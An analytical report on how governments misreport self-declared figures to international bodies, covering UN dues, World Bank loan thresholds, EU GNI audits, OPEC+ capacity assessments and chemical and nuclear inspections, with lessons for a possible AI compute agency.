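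Lebanon and Iran appealed to the Committee in 2024 over exchange rates. The UN's term "market exchange rate" also covers official rates that governments set. If prices double while the official rate stays the same, a country's income in dollars doubles even though it produces no more. Lebanon's prices rose by an average of 51 per cent a year between 2017 and 2022, and its income looked much higher at the market rate than at any of the alternative rates.

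The Committee finds such cases by comparing each country's growth in dollar income per head, and the valuation of its currency, with the averages for all members. The test identified seven countries, and the Committee replaced the rates of three: Lebanon, Iran and Venezuela. For most or all of the base years, it used rates adjusted for the difference between the country's inflation and that of the United States. Lebanon's share of the budget fell from 0.036 to 0.022 per cent. Iran had asked for the rate that the UN uses for its own payments, which would have given it a lower dollar income, and one Committee member agreed. The Committee refused, and Iran's share rose from 0.371 to 0.386 per cent.

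Both appeals concerned how national income was converted into dollars, not whether the accounts were accurate. A government could report its income correctly in rials and still argue for a conversion rate that halved the figure in dollars.

Libya sent the UN revised accounts, and its share of world income rose from 0.033 to 0.054 per cent although its economy had shrunk. Its assessment rate more than doubled, from 0.018 to 0.040 per cent, which added about $700,000 to its yearly bill. Libya asked the Committee to review its exchange rate, without success. The earlier figures may have been too low, but that alone does not show that anyone falsified them. Statistical offices often publish provisional accounts and correct them later, and the Committee notes that such corrections can be large. The revisions raised Libya's dues, so saving on dues was probably not the government's main aim.

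A third dispute was over which territories and people to count in each country's figures. One Committee member wanted to move the figures for Mayotte from France to the Comoros and those for the Chagos Archipelago to Mauritius, and to add Northern Cyprus to Cyprus and Kosovo to Serbia. The same member asked the UN to use Russia's latest census. Another member objected that the census counted the people of Crimea, which the General Assembly regards as part of Ukraine.

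A larger population could lower Russia's bill by reducing its income per head, which was close to the world average. The other members rejected the proposal, and too few members were present for the Committee to vote. An accurate count of Crimea's population would not have settled the disagreement. A compute agency would similarly have to decide which state may declare a data centre in disputed territory.

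The Committee also works with accounts that follow different rules. Five countries, including North Korea and Iraq, still use a UN accounting standard from 1968, which measures an economy's full productive capacity less accurately than the newer standards. Judging by the Committee's figures for each country, these five together have less than 0.4 per cent of world income, so the effect on other members is small.

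### Reported income near a loan threshold

Better evidence of understated income comes from development lending, where a low figure can be worth much more. The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) gives poor countries grants and cheap loans, and eligibility depends partly on having an income per head below a threshold. *Does It Pay to Be Poor?* (Kerner, Jerven and Beatty, 2017) examined reported income near that threshold and found signs of under-reporting among countries that depended heavily on aid.

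The threshold makes such a test possible. There is no reason for countries' true incomes to cluster just below a line the Bank has drawn, so an unusual number of reports there suggests that somebody has adjusted them. At the UN, most countries gain a little from any lower figure, so under-reporting would be spread over the whole range and much harder to detect.

However, a pattern across many countries cannot show which of them understated their income or how they did it. An official might invent a number, or might only delay a revision that would add small businesses to the total. Governments also can't fully control which side of the threshold they fall on, because the Bank converts their accounts into dollars with its own exchange-rate formula. And IDA considers a country's ability to borrow elsewhere, so a country that crosses the threshold does not lose its loans at once, which reduces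 the reward for staying below it.

The study therefore indicates that some governments probably shade income figures when enough money depends on them, but it doesn't show that they do so for the much smaller savings at the UN.

### How the European Union checks income

The European Union also charges its members according to GNI, but it checks their accounts much more closely. Each member pays the same percentage of its GNI, and these payments are the EU's largest source of revenue. Voting weight depends on population instead. Most decisions in the Council, where the governments meet, need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A member could gain voting weight by over-declaring its population and save money by under-declaring its income, but it would have to misstate two separate figures to do both.

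EU member states send Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, a detailed description of how they calculate GNI. Its staff check the sources and methods and visit the national statistical offices. If they find a weakness, such as poor coverage of undeclared work, they can enter a formal reservation. A year's figure normally becomes final after four years, but a reservation keeps the disputed part open to revision, and the member may have to pay the difference later.

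Britain received such a bill in October 2014. After revisions to GNI figures going back many years, the European Commission asked it for another €2.1 billion by 1 December. Britain's own statisticians had produced the higher figures, partly to deal with Eurostat's reservations. Because the members divide a common budget, those whose income had been revised up by less were due money back. France was due about €1 billion.

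The British prime minister, David Cameron, refused to pay by the deadline. The EU's finance ministers then agreed to let members pay later, and Britain paid in two instalments in 2015, without interest. Britain's rebate on its EU contributions also cut the net cost by about half. The checks corrected methods that had produced too low a figure, and nobody had to show that Britain had lied.

The main difference between the EU and the UN is that an EU member that reports too little income may have to pay back what it saved, while a UN member can keep it. The General Assembly normally leaves a scale unchanged for three years, even if members revise their accounts in the meantime. Some members of the UN Committee want to recalculate it every year, but many others object that this would make bills less predictable. Even yearly recalculation would only correct future payments.

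### Why false figures seem rare at the UN

The UN Committee looks for anomalies in members' dollar incomes, but a government that left out the same 2 per cent of its income every year would not produce one, so some falsification may go unnoticed. However, governments have several reasons not to falsify their figures.

Understating national income saves a state little relative to the amount it hides. India would have to hide a tenth of its economy to save less than $5 million a year, and its statisticians, ministers and central bankers would all have to work with the false accounts or keep a second, accurate set.

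Governments that want to pay less can also withhold the money. Unpaid regular-budget dues stood at $1.46 billion in October 2026, and India's representative told the Assembly's budget committee that one member, left unnamed, owed more than 90 per cent of them. According to Business Standard, the United States owed over $4 billion to the regular and peacekeeping budgets even after paying $725 million towards the regular budget in September. A lower income figure would have done little to reduce the dues of a country at the ceiling, but late payment saves it cash at once. Late payment also does more damage to the UN than a lower income figure would. The United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* reports that record arrears of $1.6 billion at the end of 2025 forced the organisation to start the next year by conserving cash.

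Other uses of the same statistic can discourage under-declaring. A low national income makes a government's debts look heavier to lenders and, under the IMF's quota formula, weakens the country's claim to votes. EU members also have a reason to report a larger economy, because they must keep their deficits and debts within set percentages of GDP, a closely related figure. But the UN does not control the institutions that create these incentives, and outside incentives don't always discourage under-declaring. A poor country near the income threshold for cheap IDA loans can gain from a low figure through both the loans and lower UN dues.

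Similarly, a country that over-declared its external debt would get a larger deduction at the UN but would also alarm its creditors. Fewer others would use a compute declaration made only for a new agency, so a state would risk less by falsifying it.

Averaging income over several years delays the gain from under-declaring but does little to reduce it, which limits how much it discourages false figures. Under the UN's method, each of the latest three years counts for about a quarter of the result and each of the earlier three for about a twelfth. Income in 2022 therefore has a weight of a quarter in the bills for 2025, 2026 and 2027. If the next scale follows the same pattern, it will have a weight of a twelfth in each of the following three years. The six weights add up to one. A government that under-declared its income for 2022 would therefore eventually save about as much as if that year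 alone had set one year's bill, but it would not have the full amount until 2030, and only if revisions in the meantime left the false figure in place.

Averaging works better against a country that falsifies a single year's figure to get below a threshold. If a country under-declared by 10 per cent in one recent year, its three-year average would fall by only about 3.3 per cent and its six-year average by 1.7 per cent.

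For compute, the same method would cause large errors even if every state reported honestly. Suppose a state doubles its compute every year, from 1 unit to 32 over the six base years. Its six-year average is 10.5 units and its average for the last three years is 18.7, so the agency would charge it for the mean of the two, about 14.6. The UN starts billing on a new scale three years after the last base year, and by then the state would hold 256 units. Shares would still be correct if all members' compute grew equally fast, but a state that was catching up would pay too little for years. If the agency used the same average for votes, that state would also have too few votes.

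## Oil reserves, capacity and output in OPEC and OPEC+

Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) gain from over-declaring some figures about their oil and under-declaring others, whereas a UN member reports one income figure and saves money if it is low. An OPEC government that claims large reserves or high production capacity can ask for a larger quota, the amount of oil it may produce. Once it has the quota, it can hide production above it by reporting low output.

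Each OPEC member has one vote regardless of these figures, and important decisions need unanimity. Since 2016 OPEC has set production limits with Russia and other exporters in an alliance known as OPEC+, which also works by consensus.

Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* distinguishes four figures. Capacity is what a country could produce over a long period. The baseline is the figure the group adopts for each country, and the quota, or target, is the baseline less any agreed cut. Output is what the country pumps.

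Suppose a country can produce 5 million barrels a day, pumps 4.6 million and has to cut 10 per cent from its baseline. With an honest baseline of 5 million, its quota is 4.5 million, so it is 100,000 over. If it persuades the group to accept a baseline of 5.2 million, its quota rises to 4.68 million and the same output is within the limit. It could also leave the baseline alone and falsely report output of 4.5 million.

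In the four-state compute example, a state that over-declared to win votes also raised its own bill. The oil producer loses nothing by reporting higher capacity or lower output, so it can do both. Using two numbers removes the opposing incentives but leaves a reason to misreport each number. It also simplifies checking, because auditors can concentrate on exaggeration in the capacity figure and concealment in the output figure. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also collect separate figures for computing capacity and its use. If an agency gave votes for the first and limited the second, its members would have the same incentives as the oil producer.

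### The reserve revisions of the 1980s

OPEC first gave most of its members individual production limits in 1982. Over the next six years, six members sharply raised the reserves they declared. The table uses BP's annual statistical review; other compilations date some of the increases a year or two later.

| Country | Year of the increase | Before (billion barrels) | After (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
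| Kuwait | 1984 | 67 | 93 |
| Venezuela | 1985 | 28 | 55 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 33 | 97 |
| Iran | 1986 | 59 | 93 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 72 | 100 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 170 | 255 |

Together these revisions added more than 260 billion barrels, about eleven years of world consumption at the time. No government announced discoveries on that scale, although Venezuela began to count more of its very heavy oil.

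Many analysts think the governments were competing for quotas when they raised their reserve figures. Ministers discussed reserves as one of several criteria for sharing out production, and a government that let only its neighbours' figures rise would have weakened its own case. The new totals for Kuwait, Iran, the Emirates and Iraq were all between 93 and 100 billion barrels, up from between 33 and 72 billion. But OPEC never adopted a formula that turned reserves into quotas, so a higher figure could strengthen a government's argument but did not guarantee it a larger quota.

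The other explanation is that the old figures were too low. Foreign companies had made many of the estimates before governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. These companies had more oil than they could sell and little reason to disclose it to governments that wanted faster production and higher taxes. The new national companies then corrected the estimates, partly by assuming that they could extract a larger share of the oil in each field.

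Much of Saudi Arabia's increase was probably a correction of an earlier underestimate. In 2019 the government published the result of an audit by DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas consultancy, which supported a figure of more than 260 billion barrels. The kingdom had pumped roughly 100 billion barrels since 1988. If the old estimate of 170 billion had been right, about 70 billion would have remained, and later discoveries and better technology are unlikely to account for the whole difference. However, the state company Aramco commissioned the audit before selling shares to investors.

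Kuwait's figure is more doubtful. In 2006 *Petroleum Intelligence Weekly*, a trade publication, reported that internal Kuwaiti records put reserves at about 48 billion barrels, half the official total. The Emirates declared 97.8 billion barrels for more than twenty years while pumping roughly a billion a year. That figure would be accurate only if additions to reserves had almost exactly matched the amount extracted.

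Both explanations can be true. Governments could have corrected low estimates at any time after nationalisation, but the introduction of quotas gave them a reason to do so in the 1980s and to choose a high figure.

### Why OPEC uses outside estimates of output

OPEC publishes two sets of output figures each month. Members report one set, and the other averages outside estimates from "secondary sources", mostly trade publications and data companies. OPEC uses the secondary-source figures to monitor quotas. Otherwise, it would have to rely on members to report their own overproduction.

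OPEC had first tried audits. In 1985 it hired a Dutch accounting firm to check members' production and exports, but the auditors did not get enough access and the attempt failed. Outside estimators can work without a government's permission because they can track tankers and question buyers. They have more trouble measuring oil that a country refines and uses at home.

Estimates of a country's output can differ by more than the quota breach they are used to detect. In September 2026 the Emirates, which had by then left OPEC, pumped 3.917 million barrels a day according to OPEC's secondary sources. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly oil-importing countries, expected 4.4 million. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) calculates that the lower figure was 470,000 above the quota the Emirates would have had in May. The excess would have been about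 twice as large by the IEA's figure. The Emirati state oil company disputed the data but offered no alternative.

The producers also choose as a group who makes the outside estimates, though a single member cannot easily change an estimate. OPEC+ stopped using the IEA's figures in 2022, and in 2025 it replaced the US government's energy statistics office and the consultancy Rystad with three other data providers.

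A reliable estimate also doesn't stop a country from overproducing. In May 2025 Argus Media named Kazakhstan and Iraq as the most notable of the members that had consistently exceeded their targets since the start of 2024. OPEC+ asks such members to compensate with deeper cuts later, and it had to repeat the request at that month's meeting.

### From three consultancies to one

Baselines caused a separate dispute. Some members had expanded their capacity and wanted larger quotas, while African members whose capacity had fallen resisted cuts to theirs, as CursDeGuvernare's *OPEC+ a decis să întrerupă seria de creșteri de producție* explains. A high baseline helps even a country that cannot fill its quota, because it protects the country from a percentage cut, as in the compute example.

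OPEC+ had planned to introduce new baselines in 2025. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ to discuss update to production capacities* (2025), members disagreed about the process, which included assessments by the consultancies Rystad, Wood Mackenzie and IHS, and the group postponed the baselines to 2026 and then to 2027.

On 28 May 2025, ministers told OPEC's secretariat to develop a method for assessing every member's "maximum sustainable production capacity" (official statement in SPA, *39th OPEC and Non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting Held*). They approved the method on 30 November. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, called it the most transparent way to determine production levels (Choukeir and Abdallah, 2025, *OPEC+ meeting’s outcome a turning point, Saudi energy minister says*).

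According to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), a member's capacity is the highest average daily crude output that it can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. A field that can pump 1 million barrels a day but has to close for 36 days of maintenance would count for about 900,000. A field that needs six months of work before it can pump anything would not count.

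The definition still leaves room for judgement. Prince Abdulaziz said that the assessments would consider planned drilling and new projects, so an assessor must decide which of them will produce oil in time. A country cannot prove its capacity by pumping at full capacity for a year without breaching its quota, so the assessor has to estimate how much oil its wells, pipelines and processing plants could handle.

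DeGolyer and MacNaughton was to review the production capacity of 19 of the 22 OPEC+ members between January and September 2026. According to Enterprise's *Opec+'s new capacity audit, explained*, every member's quota would then be set at the same percentage of its assessed capacity. The group would repeat the review every year, so a country whose figure was too low could seek a correction the following year, and a country that had gained from a high figure would have to defend it again.

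Russia, Venezuela and Iran, which are under Western sanctions, objected to an American auditor. Enterprise reported that an Indian firm would assess Russia and Venezuela. Iran's capacity figure for 2027 would be its average output in August, September and October 2026. Argus, one of OPEC's secondary sources, reported that those sources would supply the output figures, but Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) wrote that Iran had used its own data. If Iran did supply the data, it had a reason to report high output in those three months. Even with outside estimates, Iran could raise its figure by pumping more, and wells it left idle would not count.

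Members can also gain under this system by building real capacity. Enterprise expected a wave of investment, especially in the Gulf, where producers can expand cheaply. As with coffee stocks, a member could earn a larger quota by adding wells it was not allowed to use fully. Other members might then invest to keep their shares.

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began at the end of February 2026 and disrupted expansion projects across the Middle East. Estimates of future capacity became uncertain, and completion of the review slipped to mid-November, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call*. The 90-day limit, read literally, would exclude a damaged plant that needed four months of repairs, even if it had worked well for years.

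### Iraq's numbers

DeGolyer and MacNaughton put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, according to an Iraqi government spokesman quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat from the *Washington Post*. The spokesman said this understated the country's real potential. Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* reported that the oil minister had written to OPEC to insist on 5.2 million. Others reported a larger claim.

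| Figure for Iraq in late 2026 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Quota | 4.431 |
| October output, OPEC's secondary sources | 4.491 |
| October output, reported by Iraq | 4.888 |
| Capacity, IEA | 4.87 |
| Capacity, DeGolyer and MacNaughton | 4.92 |
| Capacity, oil minister's letter | 5.2 |
| Quota that Iraq requested | 5.9 |
| Capacity, Iraqi claim reported by OilPrice | about 6 |

Iraq reported more output than the outside estimate, whereas a country hiding a breach would report less. Its own figure was 457,000 barrels a day over its quota, while the outside estimate was only 60,000 over. Iraq may have reported a high figure because OPEC judges compliance by the outside estimate, so a high report does Iraq little harm. The high figure also supports Iraq's argument about capacity, because a country already pumping 4.888 million barrels a day can hardly have a capacity much below that.

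This does not show that Iraq falsified its output, because the outside sources may have missed oil, especially in wartime. Iraq's oil minister argued that Iraq was complying because its exports were within acceptable limits. However, UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity*, which relays OilPrice's report, points out that OPEC+ limits production, including oil for domestic use.

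The IEA's figure is within 50,000 barrels a day of the consultants' assessment, which makes a capacity of 6 million hard to believe. The claim of 5.2 million is only 6 per cent above the assessment, and different assumptions about maintenance or new projects might explain the gap.

Iraq had a strong reason to contest even a reasonable assessment. Its quota was already 90 per cent of its assessed capacity, so it would lose production under any common percentage below 90. At 90 per cent, raising the assessment to 5.2 million barrels a day would add about 252,000 barrels a day to its quota, worth around $5.5 billion a year at $60 a barrel. Iraq could pump the new quota of 4.68 million even if the consultants' lower figure was right.

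Kazakhstan also asked for a higher assessment. Its quota for November was 1.628 million barrels a day, and the IEA estimated that it had pumped 1.76 million in October, according to UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment*. A large expansion of its Tengiz field started production in January 2025. But drone strikes interrupted exports through its main pipeline in July, and output fell by about a fifth. The assessors had to decide whether wells still count in full when the country cannot safely export their oil.

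### What ministers approved in November 2026

On 29 November 2026, ministers approved the results of the assessment as the reference for 2027 baselines, according to the statement reproduced in Okaz's *«أوبك»: الموافقة على الجدول الزمني لميثاق التعاون.. التنفيذ يناير 2027*. They noted that some countries wanted further talks with the consultants and set a deadline of the end of March 2027. They postponed the decision on output levels to 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allowed.

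Accounts of the meeting differ on how much this settled. TASS reported that ministers had endorsed the results as a benchmark for quotas. Mint's *OPEC+ fails to agree on 2027 oil output plan*, drawing on Reuters, reported that the group had postponed using them and described Iraq's figure as preliminary. Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said that approval of the maximum capacities would come in June. Ministers most likely agreed to base quotas on the assessment but left the disputed national figures open. OPEC+ published no table of results, so outsiders cannot tell how many countries objected or how large the disagreements were.

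The members now have a common definition of capacity and have agreed that assessed capacity, rather than past production alone, should guide their baselines. An outside firm provides the first capacity figure for most of them. In the 1980s a government could triple its declared reserves without an outside check. Iraq is disputing an initial figure of 4.92 million barrels a day and has to explain to engineers why it should be higher.

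The members still have to bargain over the percentage of capacity each may produce, total output, and what to do with about 2 million barrels a day of cuts dating from 2022, which were due to last until the end of 2026. The consultants can't settle these questions by measuring oilfields more accurately. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ holds October production targets steady as focus shifts to 2027 quotas* points out that an increase for one producer could leave less for the others. Even a country that accepts its own assessment therefore has reason to question other members'. Delegates said that existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter of 2027. The next annual assessment, for 2028, is due to begin in March 2027, when the talks about this one are supposed to end.

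### Leaving over a number

Members that dislike their figures can leave. In November 2023, after outside consultancies had reviewed Angola's capacity, OPEC+ set the country's 2024 target at 1.11 million barrels a day. Angola wanted 1.18 million and left OPEC in January 2024. Its oil minister, Diamantino Azevedo, said that Angola gained nothing from membership and was defending its own interests. News reports usually attribute the exit to the quota. Both explanations are plausible, but Angola pumped only about 1.1 million barrels a day in 2024, so the target would hardly have limited its output. The dispute may have mattered more for future investment and standing than for that year's sales.

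The United Arab Emirates was in the opposite position. *Opec+ agrees to keep output levels unchanged* (Rahman, 2025) put its capacity at 4.85 million barrels a day. Its quota in May 2026 would have been about 3.45 million, or 71 per cent of capacity. It announced its departure in late April and left on 1 May. Its energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, said the decision followed a review of production policy and future capacity. He denied that it reflected political considerations or any division with partners (Elimam and Choukeir, *UAE says OPEC, OPEC+ exit was sovereign strategic decision, not political move*). *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash*, a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, links the exit to years of requests for a larger quota.

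The minister's reference to future capacity is consistent with Reuters' explanation, since a country that is expanding its capacity has more to gain from producing without a limit. But the Emirates left halfway through a review that favoured it. A common rate of 90 per cent would have raised its quota to about 4.4 million. It may have doubted that the other members would apply the results, or the war may have made it unwilling to wait. Its higher output since then does not show why it left. Richard Bronze of the consultancy Energy Aspects attributes the increase mainly to the Emirates' willingness to take risks and restart exports early, and less to its freedom from quotas.

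Iraq's threats came after that exit. In June 2026 media reports said that Iraq might leave if its quota did not rise, which the oil ministry denied (Xinhua, *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation*, 2026). On 30 November, the day after the ministers' meeting, a deputy prime minister said that Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day. That is more than the capacity claimed in the oil minister's letter, and if the quota were set at 90 per cent of capacity, Iraq would need a capacity of nearly 6.6 million. According to a senior Iraqi official, Iraq had already made the request to Saudi Arabia, which refused.

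Sources told Reuters the same day that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. Khaleej Times' *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, dispute with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the ministry again denied this and called its position "purely technical". Reuters also reported that the United States had pressed Iraq to leave, so the capacity figure was not the only influence on the decision. Some Iraqi officials argued that quotas were holding back the country's revenue. Others wanted to stay because membership gave Iraq influence over oil policy and helped support prices.

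## Council seats and inspections under the chemical and nuclear treaties

OPEC's auditors failed in the 1980s because governments did not give them enough access. Two other organisations have treaty rights to enter factories and reactors, which makes them the closest models for an AI agency with inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In both, a large industry helps a state win a seat on the governing council, while the state's declarations largely determine where inspectors go. If both depended on the same declaration, a government that wanted a seat but no inspectors would have reasons both to over-declare and to under-declare.

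### What brings chemical inspectors

The convention bans chemical weapons but lets industry use many of the chemicals that go into them. It lists these in three schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. Each year, governments declare the sites that handle more than a set amount, and a larger amount usually opens a site to routine inspection. The convention's Verification Annex sets these yearly thresholds:

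| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin, in research laboratories | 100 grams | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
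| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol is an ink solvent and an ingredient of mustard gas. A plant that made 12 tonnes of it a year could avoid routine inspection by reporting 9, but it would have to under-report every year. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to each of the previous three years and to the forecast for the next, so a true figure of 12 tonnes for 2023 would keep the site open to inspection until the end of 2026.

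A state gains less by shortening its list of sites. The OPCW's yearly limit on inspections of a country's Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites combined is three plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, up to 20. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections, or seven if it leaves out 20 sites. A country with 400 sites could still receive 20 inspections if it left out 40. The main reason to under-declare is therefore to hide a particular site.

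Declared capacity is harder to dispute under the Chemical Weapons Convention than in OPEC+. The convention defines a plant's capacity as its nameplate figure, demonstrated in test runs, or its design capacity if it has no nameplate figure.

### Seats based on other figures

*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member one vote in the annual conference. The conference elects a 41-member Executive Council for two-year terms, and 16 of those seats go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions.

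| Region | Council seats | Seats for the largest chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
| Rotating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |

These seats matter because the Council handles disputes between members, alleged uses of chemical weapons and concerns about challenge inspections, which one member can request on another's territory (OPCW, *Executive Council*). Important decisions need 28 of the 41 votes, so the 16 industrial members could block any of them by voting together.

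The article ranks chemical industries by "internationally reported and published data", not by the declarations that bring inspectors. Members' dues don't depend on these declarations either, because they follow the UN scale of assessments. A state that over-declared its thiodiglycol would attract inspectors without improving its claim to a seat or changing its dues.

When the figures are separate, as in OPEC, a state's incentives do not oppose each other, but it can gain by under-declaring scheduled chemicals and exaggerating its published industry figures. The convention does not specify which publications count, and international industry statistics usually come from national statistics offices, so a government could influence both sets of figures.

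A country would gain less from exaggerating the published figure, though, because only its rank in its region matters. Suppose the fourth-largest chemical industry in Asia has sales of $50 billion and the fifth-largest $45 billion. The fifth country would have to overstate its sales by more than 11 per cent to overtake the fourth, and the largest would gain nothing by exaggerating.

Even an undisputed rank does not guarantee a seat. The article lets each region take "other regional factors" into account, and the conference must elect the members. Russia has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe by most measures, but it failed to win re-election to the Council in November 2023, largely because of its war against Ukraine.

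### Seats for advanced nuclear states

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 of them, choosing the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and the most advanced state in each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 by region. In 1969 the United States said the designated seats already had "11 de facto permanent members".

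The IAEA's statute does not explain how to measure advancement. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the argument from the 1956 negotiations onwards. Egypt said then that countries claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it. Belgium, a leading uranium producer at the time, thought that producers had a right to seats. By 1969, nine years after the Congo's independence, Belgium no longer controlled the uranium mines there and wanted the criteria to include installed nuclear power and the ability to make and process reactor fuel.

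Spain's 1982 proposal came closest to a rule based on verified numbers. It would have given the designated seats to the states with the largest nuclear generating capacity, according to information "available to and verified by the Agency". Developing countries largely ignored the plan because they wanted more elected seats. In 1988 a working group tested six possible measures, including population, nuclear power and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor would be enough.

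Three experts drew up a scorecard in 1989, reproduced in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995). It gave each country a mark of up to 7 in seven fields and multiplied the marks by these weights:

| Field | Weight |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power and industry | 7 |
| Fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing | 7 |
| Safety | 5 |
| Research | 5 |
| International cooperation | 3 |
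| Medicine, farming and other uses | 3 |
| Uranium production | 1 |

The maximum was 217 points. One extra mark for the fuel cycle was worth 7 points, as much as full marks for uranium production. The experts took into account suggestions about the criteria from countries competing for seats. A country could therefore improve its position by arguing about the weights rather than misreporting its reactors, much as the American founders argued over the three-fifths ratio.

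If the Board had adopted the scorecard, it would have created opposing incentives, because enrichment and reprocessing earn points and also attract the most intensive inspections. But members could not agree on criteria in 1995. Two years later an expert group had a longer list of criteria, printed in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997). It included total generating capacity, which favours large countries, and capacity per head, which favours small ones with many reactors. The group could not agree on how to weight the criteria. The Board's chairman proposed using the list only as a guideline, as part of a wider package that failed.

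Politics has overridden technical rank on the Board too. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt for the African seat in place of South Africa, which had a far more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid rule. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, could not stand for an elected seat for about 30 years because no regional group would admit it. The Far East group admitted it after negotiations at the 2025 General Conference, according to Mayhew.

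### How declared material sets the inspection effort

States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. The agency's standard agreement, published in 1972, limits how much routine inspection this can bring. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum number of person-days a year is

30 × √E

E is the plant's plutonium stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The inspection limit for such a plant is never below 450 person-days, though very small holdings and reactors have separate, lower limits.

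A plant that declares 900 kg of plutonium can receive up to 900 person-days of inspection. If it declares 800 kg, the maximum falls to 849, a reduction of less than 6 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 8 kg per bomb as its yardstick, so the missing 100 kg could make about 12 bombs. Under-declaring would therefore do little to reduce inspections, but it would help a state that wanted to keep plutonium secret. The IAEA often uses less than the maximum and also considers what else it knows about a country.

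The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers are exempt from this duty and choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. All five also regularly hold designated seats on the Board, so some of the states with the safest seats have the least to fear from declaring their facilities.

### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. It submitted its first report on 4 May, according to the IAEA. In it, North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, and the liquid waste from producing it. It said both came from a single campaign in 1990 to reprocess spent reactor fuel, which means chemically separating out the plutonium. The IAEA sampled the plutonium and the waste at the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished reprocessing plant.

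The samples contradicted North Korea's report. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the americium in a sample shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium. The results pointed to several reprocessing campaigns between 1989 and 1991. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the waste also did not match the declared plutonium, which suggested that North Korea had more than it had reported. But the samples could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

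A mismatch did not by itself prove deceit. The IAEA noted that mistakes in first reports were common and that closer investigation usually cleared them up. North Korea resolved some minor inconsistencies, but the major ones remained.

The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two structures missing from the report. Both looked like nuclear waste stores disguised with planted trees and other camouflage, according to a history on a United Nations website. Measuring any waste inside could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The country called the buildings military sites and refused access. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, a rarely used power to visit places outside the routine programme. The Board supported him on 25 February.

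North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach of its obligations on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. According to WISE International, a campaign group, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In a September letter to the agency, reproduced in a United Nations document, its government said that the dispute was political and that inspections alone could not settle it. An agreement with the United States froze the country's plutonium production in 1994 but postponed the question of its past production.

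North Korea's case shows that a partial declaration can be riskier than declaring nothing, because inspectors could compare the declared plutonium and waste. Declaring nothing would also have been risky, since inspectors might have found traces of plutonium in the laboratory. The case provides no evidence about a trade-off between seats and inspections, because North Korea had no designated seat to protect.

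### Why omissions are harder to catch

Nuclear inspectors, like those who counted coffee stocks, can check what a state claims more easily than what it leaves out. Suppose a state declares 100 containers of plutonium but 10 do not exist. Inspectors who pick 20 containers at random from the state's list have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the state instead has 110 containers and hides 10 in an undeclared building, inspectors could check all 100 declared containers and find nothing wrong.

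Inspectors can find hidden material only with a clue, such as a chemical mismatch, a satellite image, a trade record or an informer. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from the IAEA before the Gulf War of 1991, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. Time's *Bomb Brigades* linked the agency's firmness towards North Korea to its wish to avoid another such embarrassment.

The same problem can hurt a state that tells the truth. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept few records. It later said it had none left, but inspectors could not confirm this. After the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly over those weapons, American investigators found no stockpiles.

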